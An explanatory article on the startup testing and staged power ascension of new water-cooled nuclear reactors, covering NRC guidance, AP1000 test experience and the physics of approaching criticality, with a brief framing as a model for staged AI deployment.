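# Startup testing and staged power ascension of new nuclear reactors, and its use as a model for AI deployment

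## What a startup test program is for

Startup testing is the series of tests that the owner of a new nuclear power plant carries out from the first loading of fuel to operation at full power. It follows preoperational tests, which are done after construction and before fuel is loaded, and the two together make up the plant's initial test program. In the last phase, power ascension, operators raise the reactor from about 5 percent of full power to 100 percent in steps, pausing to run tests and review the results. Like reactors, new artificial intelligence systems can have failures that appear only in use, so the nuclear procedure is a possible model for releasing them in stages.

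The last of the evidence that a nuclear plant is safe to run comes from tests with fuel in the core and the plant at power, because engineers cannot measure some properties of a reactor any other way. They can check pumps, wiring and alarms before loading fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, gives examples of what they cannot check then in its main guidance on the subject, Regulatory Guide 1.68, *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013). One example is how the main steam isolation valves behave at high flow. These valves seal the pipes that carry steam toward the turbine, and only the core can produce enough heat to fill those pipes with steam at full flow. Another is a 100 percent load rejection, in which the generator abruptly loses its electrical load while the core is still making its full heat, and the plant has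 to send that heat somewhere else. The examples also include the performance of the fuel and control rods.

### How a water-cooled reactor makes power

When the nucleus of a uranium-235 atom absorbs a neutron, it usually splits into two lighter nuclei, called fission products, and releases heat and two or three new neutrons. Some of those neutrons split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Water flows through the core, the part of the reactor that holds the fuel. The water slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to cause fission, and carries the heat away. In a boiling-water reactor, this water turns to steam inside the reactor vessel and drives the turbine directly. In a pressurized-water reactor, high pressure keeps the water liquid, and its heat passes through metal tubes to a second water circuit, where steam forms.

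Physicists describe a chain reaction by a ratio, k, which is the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. If k is below 1, the reaction dies away. If k is exactly 1, the reaction just sustains itself, a state called criticality. A reactor can be critical at a few watts or at several thousand megawatts, because criticality requires only that each generation of fissions replace the last. To raise power, operators let k rise very slightly above 1, then bring it back to 1 at the new power level. They can do this by moving the control rods, which absorb neutrons, so pulling them out raises k and pushing them in lowers it.

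Thermal power is the heat the core produces, and percentages of power are measured against its licensed maximum. Only about a third of the heat becomes electricity, so a large reactor with a limit of 3,400 megawatts of heat supplies roughly 1,100 megawatts of electricity. At 5 percent power, its core already produces 170 megawatts of heat.

A reactor trip, or scram, is the rapid insertion of the control rods to stop the chain reaction. The protection system starts one automatically when a measurement passes a set limit, and operators can start one by hand. A trip ends the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive fission products continue to give off heat, called decay heat. In a core that has run for a long time, decay heat is 6 or 7 percent of the earlier power at first and a little over 1 percent an hour later. In the 3,400-megawatt reactor, 1 percent is 34 megawatts, enough to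 damage the fuel if water stops carrying the heat away.

Looking for problems at low power first has two advantages. A new core that has run only briefly and at low power holds few fission products, so it has little decay heat, and an accident could release little radioactive material. The NRC staff also point out that faults in design or construction are easier for a plant's owner to correct if the reactor has produced as little power as possible when they are found.

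In many startup tests, the test team deliberately causes a transient and compares the plant's response with the prediction. A transient is a change in plant conditions, such as a turbine trip or a pump stopping, to which the plant must respond safely.

### The six objectives

The NRC gives six primary objectives for an initial test program:

1. Provide additional assurance that the design is adequate.
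2. Validate the analytical models of the plant, as far as practical.
3. Verify that the assumptions used to predict the plant's response to expected transients and postulated accidents are correct or conservative.
4. Provide assurance that the builders constructed the plant and installed its equipment according to the design.
5. Familiarize the operating and technical staff with the plant.
6. Verify by trial use, as far as practical, that the operating and emergency procedures are adequate.

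The program thus tests the plant, the calculations that predicted its behavior, the people who will run it, and their written instructions.

Testing a finished plant can expose errors in its design, such as a faulty drawing that the crew followed exactly, and errors in its construction, such as a valve installed backward. The NRC asks for tests that last long enough for equipment to reach its normal temperatures and pressures. Many components fail soon after first use because of manufacturing defects or rough handling, and it is better to have these "run-in" failures during testing than in the first year of operation. Test teams should also simulate the equipment failures that can reasonably be expected during the plant's lifetime and check how systems affect one another. Operators can later use the test measurements as a baseline for spotting gradual deterioration.

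The calculations matter because no owner will break a main coolant pipe on a working plant to see whether the emergency cooling works. For the worst accidents, the case for the license therefore depends on computer models. Startup tests offer a chance to compare those models and their assumptions with a real plant under milder conditions. An assumption is conservative if it errs on the side of safety. For example, the control rod drop time assumed in an accident analysis is conservative if the rods drop faster in the test. If they drop more slowly, the analysis overstates the plant's protection. This evidence is indirect, because a model that correctly predicts a turbine trip could still be wrong about a large pipe break, where the physics is different. The NRC acknowledges this limit by attaching the phrase "to the extent practical" to its objective on models.

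The NRC wants the plant's own operators and technical personnel to help develop the tests, conduct them and evaluate the results. If a specialist contractor collected the same measurements instead, the operators would take over a machine they had never handled. The staff should also try out and correct the emergency, operating and surveillance procedures, before fuel loading where possible and during low-power tests where a procedure needs a working core. They also rehearse on a simulator of the plant.

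Since operators must run the reactor to finish testing it, the order of the tests is itself a safety measure. The NRC's rule is that plant safety should never depend entirely on untested equipment. When the plant first reaches a new power level, it relies partly on equipment that has not yet worked under those conditions, so the rule requires something already proven to back that equipment up. For instance, before a team deliberately trips the turbine at high power, it should already know that the control rods drop in time.

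The NRC wants power ascension to be "orderly and expeditious", because a program that takes too long may be a sign of weak operation and maintenance or a basic design problem.

### What the law requires and what the guide adds

The binding requirements are in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR). Criterion XI, "Test Control", in Appendix B to Part 50 requires a plant's owner to establish a test program. According to the NRC's summary, the owner must identify every test needed to show that the equipment will perform satisfactorily in service, and run those tests under written procedures that include the acceptance limits from the design documents. An acceptance criterion is a result, fixed in advance, that a test must give to pass.

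Two further provisions require license applicants to include plans for preoperational testing and initial operations in the final safety analysis report, which sets out the safety case for the plant. Section 50.34(b)(6)(iii) applies to the older, two-step route, in which the NRC first issues a construction permit and later an operating license. Section 52.79(a)(28) applies to the combined license, which covers both construction and operation.

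A combined license also includes inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria (ITAAC), which the owner must meet before loading fuel. Many preoperational tests count toward both the ITAAC and the initial test program. Tests that need fuel in the core, such as the load rejection test, cannot be ITAAC, so the NRC asks applicants to identify the related design requirements, with the supporting analyses, elsewhere in their design or safety documents.

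Regulatory Guide 1.68 describes one way of meeting these rules that the NRC staff will accept. The NRC writes of its regulatory guides that "compliance with them is not required", and an applicant may propose another method if it gives the agency an adequate basis for granting the license. In practice this freedom is limited, because an applicant whose program departs from the guide should justify each exception. Staff may treat a later departure as a violation only if the guide has become part of that plant's licensing basis, the requirements and commitments on which its license rests. By contrast, the NRC's *Regulations, Standard Review Plan, SECY Paper, and NUREG-1055*, a web page on quality assurance for new reactors, states that Appendix B "must be implemented" for activities affecting safety-related equipment.

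### Testing hardest what matters most

The regulations require tests of all structures, systems and components important to safety. Under the graded approach, tests and their documentation are more rigorous for items whose safety function is more important. The NRC gives the most attention to engineered safety features, such as emergency core cooling, which limit the consequences of an accident. Its criteria for choosing what to test also cover equipment that shuts down and cools the reactor, equipment the accident analysis relies on, and systems that contain or limit the release of radioactive material.

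The approach saves money, which the NRC openly states as an aim. It also concentrates skilled people on the tests where a missed fault would do the most harm. Its weakness is that someone must rank the equipment before testing begins, and an item ranked too low gets a lighter test than it needs. The NRC guards against this in part by including some equipment that is not formally labeled "safety-related" but still contributes to the plant's overall risk. This matters particularly in passive designs, which rely on natural forces such as gravity to cool the reactor in an accident, because many of the familiar pumps no longer carry that label.

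### Revisions and present status

The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, issued the guide in November 1973. Revisions followed in January 1977, August 1978, March 2007 and June 2013, according to the NRC's list of guides, *Power Reactors (Division 1)*. The gap of almost 29 years between the 1978 and 2007 revisions coincides with the decades in which US utilities ordered no new reactors. The NRC issued the 2013 version, Revision 4, in response to the return of new construction. According to its notice, the revision added preoperational, low-power and power ascension tests for new plants under Part 52, and tests to qualify new designs. The NRC did not intend to impose the guide on plants that already had licenses. The guide covers only water-cooled reactors, so developers of other types have to adapt it.

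NRC staff reviewed Revision 4 in February 2023 and decided to revise it, largely for editorial reasons. The agency published the decision that April in *Results of Period Review of Regulatory Guide 1.68* (2023). The staff wanted to combine companion guides, on shutting the plant down from outside the control room and on compressed-air systems, into a single document. The international standards behind the 2013 text had also changed, and the staff expected one or two applications for new reactors within several years. They knew of no fault in the technical content and judged that leaving the guide unchanged would not affect those applications. They planned to publish a draft by the end of June 2024.

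That draft appears to be late. In July 2025 the NRC's list still showed Revision 4 as the latest version, with the note "Revise". The campaign group Three Mile Island Alert reposted the agency's list of documents open for comment on June 26, 2026, as *NRC Documents for Comment* (2026). That list included a draft guide on testing diesel generators but none for 1.68. A single day's list is weak evidence, since a comment period might have opened and closed at another time.

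The regulations behind the guide may change before the guide does. On July 1, 2026 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing that would let some applicants use a new Appendix T instead of Appendix B, which contains Criterion XI. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes Appendix T as a performance-based alternative that ties quality requirements to the safety and risk significance of each item, much as the graded approach does now. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026) adds that it would end NRC oversight of suppliers in some cases. Appendix B would still apply to everyone else. The proposal would also change section 50.34, but the changes that Power Magazine describes mainly concern construction permit applications, which come before the full test plans are due. In August the American Nuclear Society's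 *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (2026) gave December 2026 as the expected date of the final rule, though the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, had said in July that it might slip into early 2027.

### The phases in order

Past applicants have typically allowed at least nine months for preoperational testing and three months for startup testing. The NRC expects applicants to justify much shorter schedules. Startup testing begins with fuel loading. Its last phase includes hold points, where named people must approve the results before power rises further.

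| Phase | State of the reactor | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Preoperational testing | No fuel in the core | Show, as far as possible without fuel, that equipment meets its design requirements |
| Fuel loading | Fuel entering the core, k below 1 | Fill the core without starting a chain reaction |
| Precritical tests | Core full, k below 1 | Check rods, instruments and coolant flow with fuel in place |
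| Initial criticality | k reaches 1 for the first time, at almost no power | Start the chain reaction under control and compare the conditions with the prediction |
| Low-power testing | Critical, up to about 5 percent power | Measure how the core behaves and compare it with the models |
| Power ascension | About 5 to 100 percent power | Test the whole plant at rising power levels and in deliberate transients |

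## Testing the plant before fuel is loaded

Preoperational testing begins when the builders hand the test team a system, such as a pump with its pipes, valves and wiring. They hand over one system at a time, so the team may be running pumps in one building while welders are still working in the next. The NRC asks that construction of a system be "essentially complete" before its tests begin, meaning that any remaining work could not affect the results.

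The builders first flush the pipes, calibrate the instruments and check the wiring, then test individual components. For example, a pump has to turn in the right direction, without too much vibration, and deliver its design flow at its design pressure. A valve has to open and close within a set time, and the lights in the control room have to show its true position. Faults found at this stage are cheap to fix, but a missed one can spoil a later test of the whole plant.

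Handover can also expose poor construction. Vogtle Unit 3 in Georgia is a Westinghouse AP1000, a pressurized-water reactor that supplies about 1,100 megawatts of electricity and relies on passive emergency cooling. Georgia Power (2022), the plant's largest owner, reported that the operator, Southern Nuclear, had to do extra remediation to meet quality and design standards during these handovers.

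A test result applies only to the system as it was when tested. If an electrician rewires a motor a week later, the new wiring is untested. The NRC therefore wants plant owners to have controls that ensure adequate retesting when a system goes back to the builders, or when someone maintains or modifies it, during or after preoperational testing. The amount of retesting needed depends on the change. A new gasket may need only a leak check, while a new pump impeller means repeating the flow test.

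### The cold hydrostatic test

The first big test of the reactor coolant system, the high-pressure circuit that carries heat away from the core, uses cold water. In the test program set out in Westinghouse's *AP1000 Design Control Document* (2011), the crew fills the circuit and raises the pressure in stages with a temporary pump, checking for leaks at each stage. If a weld or a pipe wall leaks, they repair it and repeat the test. Leaks through valve packing or bolted joints are acceptable as long as the pump can hold the pressure, since the crew can fix those parts later. Water is safer than gas for this test because it hardly compresses, so a pipe that fails releases far less energy.

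The crew at Sanmen 1 in eastern China, the world's first AP1000, did the cold test on May 25, 2016. According to Westinghouse (2016), they held the pressure at 3,107 pounds per square inch, about 40 percent above normal operating pressure, for ten minutes and found no leaks in more than 1,800 welds. The test took less than four hours. Sanmen 3, the first unit of a Chinese version of the design, had passed its cold test by February 2026, as Kraev (2026) reported in *Cold Testing Completed For China's Sanmen-3 CAP1000 Nuclear Plant*.

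### Hot functional testing

In hot functional testing, operators bring the plant to its normal operating temperature and pressure with no fuel in the reactor. This lets them check how the pipes expand and whether they vibrate when the pumps are running, which they cannot do while the circuit is cold and the water is still. The heat comes mainly from the four reactor coolant pumps, which drive water around the circuit. Friction turns nearly all the energy they give the water into heat. Electric heaters in the pressurizer, the tank that controls the circuit's pressure, supply the rest of the heat.

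An AP1000 must run at full coolant flow for at least 240 hours before fuel loading, with the water at 515°F (268°C) or hotter for at least half of that time. The test team stops at seven temperature plateaus as the plant heats up. At various temperatures, they measure each pump's flow, electric current and vibration. They also check that pipes have room to move, since a 10-meter steel pipe grows by 3 or 4 centimeters between room temperature and operating temperature. To measure leakage, they stop adding and removing water and track how much the circuit loses over a set period. Meanwhile, the operators run the plant from their own written procedures, many of them for the first time under realistic conditions.

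The steam generators also make some steam during these tests. Vogtle's operators planned to use it to bring the main turbine up to its normal speed, according to Georgia Power's *Vogtle Unit 3 begins Hot Functional Testing*. The team can also close the main steam isolation valves while they are hot and under pressure. But the pumps supply less than 1 percent of the heat that the core produces at full power, so the full-flow test of those valves and the full load rejection test have to wait until the core can supply the heat.

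Hot functional testing at Vogtle 3 began on April 25, 2021, and Georgia Power expected it to take six to eight weeks. The company did not announce that the plant had reached normal operating pressure and temperature until June 25 (*Vogtle Unit 3 reaches normal operating pressure and temperature*, 2021), and the tests ended in July. At Sanmen 2, the tests took 77 days (Dalton, *Hot Functional Testing Complete At China's Sanmen-2 AP1000 Reactor*, 2018). An AP1000 normally needs only one heat-up and cooldown, but the first three units needed a second cycle for special tests that later units can skip.

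### The parts of a test procedure

Each test follows a written procedure, and Appendix C of Regulatory Guide 1.68 lists what the procedure should contain. For example, one of the AP1000's hot functional tests covers the passive residual heat removal heat exchanger, a bank of tubes in a large tank of cool water inside the containment building. If normal cooling fails, hot water from the reactor rises into the tubes, transfers its heat to the tank and sinks back to the reactor. This natural circulation removes decay heat without a pump.

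**Prerequisites** are what the team must finish beforehand. The builders must have completed the exchanger and its pipes, the systems connected to it must have passed the relevant tests, and every measuring instrument must be calibrated.

**Initial conditions** are the state of the plant when the test starts. For this test, the reactor coolant must be at least 540°F (282°C) and the coolant pumps must be off, so that only natural circulation moves the water. The procedure also includes special precautions to protect people and equipment.

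The **acceptance criteria** for this test are minimum rates at which the exchanger must remove heat. While the coolant cools to 420°F (216°C), the team measures the flow and the temperatures at both ends of the exchanger, then calculates the rate. Westinghouse requires more than 178 million Btu per hour (about 52 megawatts) when the water leaving the reactor is at 520°F (271°C), and at least 111 million (about 33 megawatts) when it is at 420°F. The higher rate is about 1.5 percent of the core's full power, roughly the level to which decay heat falls within an hour or so of a trip.

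These figures assume that the tank is at 80°F (27°C) and that some of the tubes are plugged, as they may be later in the plant's life. On the day of the test, the tank may be warmer and all the tubes may be open, so engineers adjust the measured result to match the assumptions. Without that correction, a new exchanger could pass only because tubes that may later be plugged are still open.

The NRC also wants the criteria to account for measurement error. If the instruments could be wrong by 3 percent, a reading of 53 megawatts could mean a true value of 51.4, which would fail. To be sure of a pass, the team would need a reading of about 54.

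Data rules cover what to record and in what form. Entries are permanent, and the plant needs an agreed way to correct mistakes. The record identifies each observer and instrument, so engineers can find every test that relied on an instrument later found to be faulty.

**Restoration** means undoing temporary changes. Test teams often clip in a wire to bypass a switch, or set a valve to an unusual position. A change left in place could disable a safety system, so the team logs each one and checks it off when it is undone. The team also needs to consider whether a temporary change would make the test meaningless, as a temporary pipe around a blocked one would by hiding the blockage.

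The plant's owner should make each approved procedure available to the NRC about 60 days before using it. Inspectors may examine the procedure but do not approve it, and the owner may keep revising it. The time needed for writing, review and testing helps explain why this phase usually takes nine months or more.

Even a simple prerequisite can be missed. NRC's inspection report *Vogtle Electric Generating Plant (VEGP), Unit 4* (2023) describes a case from March 20, 2023, when a team was measuring the positions of cold pipes at the start of hot functional testing. Someone had already certified that the prerequisites were met, but NRC inspectors noticed that some of the measuring devices had expired calibrations or no calibration records, and that the team had not entered them in the equipment log. After the inspectors asked about the devices, the team stopped and repeated the work with calibrated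 ones. The NRC rated the violation as having very low safety significance. However, the cold measurements were the baseline for judging how far the pipes moved later, so an error in them would have carried through to every hot measurement.

### How ITAAC overlap with these tests

Each ITAAC, a check that a combined license requires before fuel loading, has three parts: a design commitment, the inspection, test or analysis that will check it, and the criterion for passing. In *ITAAC Closure Notification on Completion of ITAAC Item 2.1.03.07.i* (Yox, 2021), Southern Nuclear told the NRC how Vogtle 3 had met one of them. The commitment was that the structures inside the reactor vessel would withstand vibration from flowing water. Workers inspected the structures before and after running water through the vessel during hot functional testing. They found no visible damage or loose parts, as the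 criterion required.

When one test serves both programs, as this one did, the NRC wants the owner to record the result under both. The programs overlap only partly. The same item also required the vessel to contain at least eight capsules of steel samples, which engineers use to track how radiation weakens the steel over the years, and workers checked this by visual inspection rather than a test. The test program also includes many preoperational tests that are not ITAAC.

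According to Southern Company's *Historic Nuclear Regulatory Commission 103(g) finding marks a critical step*, Vogtle 3 had to satisfy 398 ITAAC (inspections, tests, analyses, and acceptance criteria) and completed the process on July 29, 2022. Three days later, Veil (2022) told the NRC's commissioners in *Finding in Accordance with 10 CFR 52.103(g)* that the staff were ready to make the finding that permits fuel loading. Vogtle 4 had to satisfy 364 ITAAC, NS Energy reported.

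The list can change during construction. NRC's *ITAAC Review Status Report* (2022) shows several Vogtle 3 items that the agency deleted through license amendments. Southern Nuclear also asked to drop the natural-circulation test of the heat exchanger described above and rely on a test with the coolant pumps running. Because the natural-circulation test was part of both the test program and the ITAAC, the NRC had to consider changes to both. A test with the pumps running can show how much heat the exchanger removes, but it gives no direct evidence that the water will start to circulate without the pumps.

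### What the tests found at Sanmen and Haiyang

Sanmen 1 and Haiyang 1, also in China, were the first two AP1000s to go through hot functional testing, in 2016. Regulators from China, India and the United States described the results in *Technical Report on Hot Functional and Startup Testing Lessons Learnt* (2021), a report of the Multinational Design Evaluation Programme (MDEP), a forum where national regulators share their reviews of new reactor designs. The report does not include the cost of the repairs. They were easier without fuel mainly because there was no decay heat to remove and no radioactivity from a running core, so crews could drain pipes and work beside the reactor vessel without receiving a radiation dose.

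One problem was in the automatic depressurization system, a set of valves that open in an accident to lower the reactor's pressure so that emergency water can flow in. When the team at Sanmen 1 tested the valves by releasing hot, high-pressure water through them, some did not work as expected. The designer modified the valves and improved the instruments that monitor them. If a valve had stuck open during the test, the plant would only have lost some hot water, whereas with a core in place the operators would have had to keep the fuel covered while the reactor lost coolant.

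At both plants, shielding material inside the containment building also failed to perform as expected. The designer analyzed the problem and changed the shielding. If the fault had gone unnoticed until the reactors were at power, more radiation than planned could have reached equipment behind the shield. Neutrons from the core make nearby steel radioactive, so the crew replacing the material would have had to limit their time there.

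The insulation in one structural module let parts of it get too hot. Fixing this took a larger repair, in which the designer changed the module's cooling airflow, insulation and structure. Cutting and welding inside containment is ordinary construction work before fuel loading, but once the reactor has run, it requires a long shutdown and radiation monitoring for every worker, and the owner loses electricity sales.

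The pipes of one safety-related system vibrated at both plants. Vibration can crack a pipe through metal fatigue, and after fuel loading a crack could release radioactive water or disable the system when it was needed. The designer changed that part of the system, and the vibration met the acceptance criteria in follow-up tests. But during the startup of Sanmen 1, the designer and the Chinese regulator found that the pipes still vibrated too much. Retightening the fasteners fixed the problem, though MDEP reports that the system still needs regular monitoring during maintenance shutdowns.

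Sanmen 1 fell behind schedule even though faults were found early. In May 2016 Westinghouse expected to load fuel by the end of the year. Both Chinese plants had an additional round of hot tests in 2017 and completed startup testing in 2018. It is unclear how much of the delay came from repairing those faults.

Measuring how pipes expand and vibrate took up much of the time on the schedule's critical path but turned up few problems. MDEP therefore recommends studying how to streamline this testing, and suggests that better checks on the installation of pipes and supports could replace some of the analysis.

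Later plants benefited from the Chinese results. Vogtle's builders, for instance, adopted a revised shielding design. Georgia Power's *Cost forecast for Vogtle* quotes an executive as saying that hot functional testing at Unit 3 had ended with "no significant issues identified". That is the owner's own assessment, but a clean result is what one would hope for from a design whose first units had already been through the same tests.

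## From fuel loading to 5 percent power

After the preoperational tests, workers lower the fuel into the reactor vessel one assembly at a time. An assembly is a bundle of long metal tubes filled with uranium pellets, and an AP1000 core holds 157 assemblies. Once loading begins, the reactor could go critical by mistake. To prevent that, the crew of a pressurized-water reactor dissolves enough boron, which absorbs neutrons, in the water to keep k well below 1 even when the core is full. Crews at boiling-water reactors rely on inserted control rods instead.

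Later the operators do want the reactor to go critical, but slowly and close to the point they predicted. In both cases they need to know how far k is from 1. No instrument measures k directly, so they infer it by counting neutrons.

### Neutrons in a core that is not yet critical

A core with k below 1 still contains some neutrons. A few come from the natural decay of the fuel, and many plants install a small neutron source to supply more. Each source neutron can start a chain of fissions that soon dies out. The US Department of Energy's training handbook *Reactor Theory (Nuclear Parameters)* (1993) gives the example of a source that adds 100 neutrons per generation to a core in which k is 0.6. The first 100 neutrons produce 60 in the next generation, then 36, then 22. Because the source keeps adding 100 more, the total climbs from 100 to 160 to 196 and levels off at 250, or 2.5 times what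 the source adds each generation.

Physicists call this effect subcritical multiplication. The multiplication factor, M, is the sum of all the generations:

M = 1 + k + k² + k³ + ... = 1/(1 − k)

When k is 0.6, M is 2.5. When k is 0.986, M is 71, and as k approaches 1, M grows without limit. Since M is inversely proportional to the gap between k and 1, halving the gap doubles the number of neutrons. In another of the handbook's examples, withdrawing control rods raises k from 0.9901 to 0.9950, and the count rate on the operators' instruments rises from 42 to 83 per second.

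### The 1/M plot

To find the critical point, operators plot 1/M, which equals 1 − k and falls to zero at criticality. A plot of M would not show where that point is, because the curve just gets steeper. Operators seldom know the strength of the neutron source, so they measure a reference count rate before the first step and divide it by the current rate. This ratio starts at 1 whatever the initial value of k, but still reaches zero when k reaches 1.

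The counts below come from DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), a chapter of the same handbook. The last column shows where a straight line through the two latest points would reach zero.

| Rod withdrawal (inches) | Counts per second | Reference count ÷ current count | Predicted critical point (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.000 | – |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 |
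| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.1 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.2 |

The handbook's full plot predicts criticality at about 13 inches, but the first two points alone predict 22 inches, which is dangerous because the reactor would go critical sooner than expected. A control rod has little effect near the end of the core, where there are few neutrons, so the first 2 inches of withdrawal hardly change k and the line starts out too shallow. The prediction is good by 12 inches, but another 2-inch step would take the reactor past criticality, so the steps have to get smaller.

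BME (2020), a laboratory manual from the Budapest University of Technology and Economics, applies the same caution to adding fuel. After each extrapolation, students add only a small fraction of the fuel they predict is still needed to reach criticality. An overestimate then does little harm, because a new measurement corrects it long before the reactor becomes critical.

Operators can also get a misleading line by reading the counter too soon. After each step, the neutron population usually takes a minute or two to settle. It takes longer near criticality, where fission chains last many more generations. An early reading is too low, which puts the predicted critical point too far away.

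### Loading the fuel

The NRC wants the owner to predict, before loading, how the count rate will change as fuel is added, or to have measurements from an essentially identical core. The crew keeps a 1/M plot throughout loading. In a pressurized-water reactor, the plot should stay well above zero because the boron is meant to keep even the full core subcritical.

Suppose a detector registers 10 counts per second with 20 assemblies in the core and 20 counts per second with 50. The ratio has halved over 30 assemblies, so the line would reach zero at 80, about half of an AP1000 core. If the crew predicted a nearly flat line, they should stop loading. The boron may be weaker than they think, or the fuel may contain more uranium-235 than labeled. The cause may also be harmless, because an assembly placed next to a detector can raise its count without changing k much. The crew would therefore compare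 the other detectors and take a water sample before deciding on the cause.

The procedure should state in advance when to stop loading and who has to approve a restart. Besides unexpected counts, the NRC suggests stopping for a failed detector, a loss of voice contact between the control room and the loading crew, or a fault in the emergency boron system. At least two detectors should normally be working in a pressurized-water reactor and three in a boiling-water reactor, with the counts from one of them audible in the control room. If the crew moves a detector, they have to rescale its counts, or the plot will show a jump not caused by the fuel.

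Clean water leaking into the vessel would dilute the boron, so workers lock the pumps and valves that could let it in. They also measure the boron concentration regularly, and more often if water from connected pipes could dilute it quickly. A senior licensed operator with no other duties supervises the loading. At least two people should be present wherever anyone is handling fuel, and they should not normally work more than 12 hours in 24. Someone visually checks each assembly's position and orientation, and there is an independent check that the crew has installed the fuel and control rods properly.

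### Testing rods and flow in the full core

With the fuel in place but k still below 1, the test team measures how long the control rods take to fall into the core. In a pressurized-water reactor, electromagnetic latches hold the rods up, and a trip cuts the current so that they fall. The accident analysis assumes a maximum drop time. A slow rod could be rubbing against a bent guide tube or a piece of debris. The team tests the rods in both cold and hot water. Water flowing up through the core slows a falling rod, so the team tests with and without coolant flow as needed to cover the conditions of a real trip.

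The NRC also asks the team to compare the rods with one another. If a rod's drop time is more than two standard deviations from the average, the team should retest the rod enough times, for example three, to be reasonably sure of the result. Suppose the limit is 2.5 seconds, the average is 1.80 and the standard deviation is 0.05. A rod that takes 1.95 seconds easily meets the limit but is outside the band from 1.70 to 1.90. The team drops it again because whatever makes it slower than the other rods might get worse.

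If the times follow a normal distribution, about one rod in 20 will have a time outside the band by chance. A retest therefore does not indicate a problem by itself, but if a rod is slow every time, the team should find out why. This comparison misses any fault that slows all the rods equally, so the team relies on the fixed limit to catch such faults.

The team tests coolant flow again because the loaded fuel resists the water. They measure the pressure drop across the core, which would be too high if debris blocked part of it, and check for vibration. They also switch off the coolant pumps and record how quickly the flow declines. The analysis of a pump failure assumes that the flow declines slowly enough to cool the fuel until the control rods have stopped the chain reaction. A pump with too little rotating mass would slow down too fast.

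### Reaching criticality

Operators usually bring a new pressurized-water reactor critical by diluting the boron. They withdraw the control rods first, so the rods are ready to drop while k approaches 1. In a boiling-water reactor, they approach criticality by withdrawing the rods. The NRC wants them to use the same rod sequence as in later startups. They continue the 1/M plot, now against boron concentration or rod position, and compare it with the predicted critical point.

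Before the team starts, the startup detectors should register at least half a count per second, with a signal-to-noise ratio above 2, which means that more than two-thirds of the recorded pulses come from neutrons rather than from electrical noise or other radiation. At half a count per second, a one-minute count averages 30 and varies randomly by about 18 percent. Reducing that variation to 5 percent requires 400 counts, which take more than 13 minutes at this rate.

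According to DOE, when there are too few neutrons to detect, operators could withdraw the control rods past the critical point without knowing it. If they kept withdrawing them, power might already be rising uncontrollably when the instruments first responded. A measurable neutron signal helps prevent this accident.

The speed of the rise also has a limit. Once k is slightly above 1, power grows exponentially, and the reactor period, τ, is the time it takes to grow by a factor of e, about 2.718:

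P = P₀e^(t/τ)

Operators often use the startup rate instead, which is the number of decades (factors of ten) by which power grows per minute. Power grows tenfold in 2.303 periods, so the startup rate is 60/(2.303τ), or 26.06/τ, where τ is the period in seconds.

Under the NRC's limit, the reactor should not pass through criticality on a period shorter than about 30 seconds. At that period, power rises by about 0.87 decades per minute (26.06/30) and doubles every 21 seconds. If nothing slowed the rise, a reactor at 1 watt would take nine and a half minutes to reach 170 megawatts, 5 percent of full power for a large core, which gives operators time to notice a mistake and insert the rods.

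They have that time because of delayed neutrons. Most neutrons appear almost instantly when a nucleus splits, but about 0.65 percent of those from uranium-235 come later, from fission products with half-lives of up to about a minute. If k exceeds 1 by less than this small share, the chain reaction cannot grow without the delayed neutrons, and it has to wait for them. DOE gives the formula for a steady period:

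τ = (β − ρ)/(λρ)

Here β is the delayed share, λ is the rate at which the sources of delayed neutrons decay, and ρ is (k − 1)/k. With the handbook's values of 0.0070 for β and 0.1 per second for λ, a 30-second period means that ρ is 0.00175 and k is about 1.0018. At k = 1.0025, the period is 18 seconds. When ρ reaches β, the reactor is prompt critical, so the instant neutrons alone can sustain the reaction. Power could then rise by several thousand percent in less than a second. The 30-second limit keeps ρ at or below a quarter of β.

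The 1/M plot never quite reaches zero in practice. Operators recognize criticality when they stop diluting or withdrawing rods and the neutron count keeps climbing instead of leveling off. As a backup, the automatic trip on high neutron levels is at its lowest setting, around 5 to 20 percent of full power. The emergency boron system is ready and the containment building is closed.

Operators compare the boron concentration or rod position at criticality with the prediction. DOE notes that a large difference would indicate that the core was not performing as designed. Owners of pressurized-water reactors have commonly accepted a difference of up to 100 parts per million of boron, or roughly 1 percent in k, and some start a review at 50. The cause could be a bad water sample, a calculation error, or fuel with the wrong enrichment (proportion of uranium-235). The owner should decide beforehand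 what operators will do if measurements depart from the prediction during the approach. The safe response is to stop adding clean water or withdrawing rods, insert the rods if necessary, and find the cause before trying again.

### The low-power tests

Once the reactor is critical, the team keeps it below about 5 percent power and measures how the core responds to changes. The team uses these measurements to check the numbers that engineers put into the accident analysis.

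**Control rod worth** is the change in k from moving a rod. The team can measure it by moving a rod a short distance, working out the change in k from the reactor's response, and repeating along the rod's length. In an example from DOE, a rod moves 16 inches in 2-inch steps. The steps near the middle change k six times as much as those at the ends, and the full 16 inches changes k by about 0.26 percent.

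The safety analysis assumes that the rods can shut the reactor down even if the most effective one sticks outside the core. If all the rods together could reduce reactivity by 7 percent, and the most effective one by 1.5 percent, the remaining 5.5 percent would have to be enough to shut the reactor down with a margin, which is typically between 1 and 5 percent. A low measurement of the rods' effect on reactivity could mean that a manufacturer put too little absorber in a rod, or that a rod has come loose from its drive and stayed behind when the drive moved.

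The **temperature coefficient** is the change in k for each degree of temperature. The team measures it by warming or cooling the water a few degrees. Warm water is less dense, so it slows fewer neutrons and k tends to fall. If power rises unexpectedly, the extra heat helps to stop the rise, and many accident analyses rely on this. Boron weakens the effect because expanding water carries some of the absorber out of the core. With a lot of boron, k can increase as the water warms. The NRC therefore wants the coefficient checked across the range of temperatures and boron concentrations at which operators may first take the reactor critical. An unexpected result might mean that the core needs too much boron because the manufacturer left out some of the solid absorbers that belong in new fuel.

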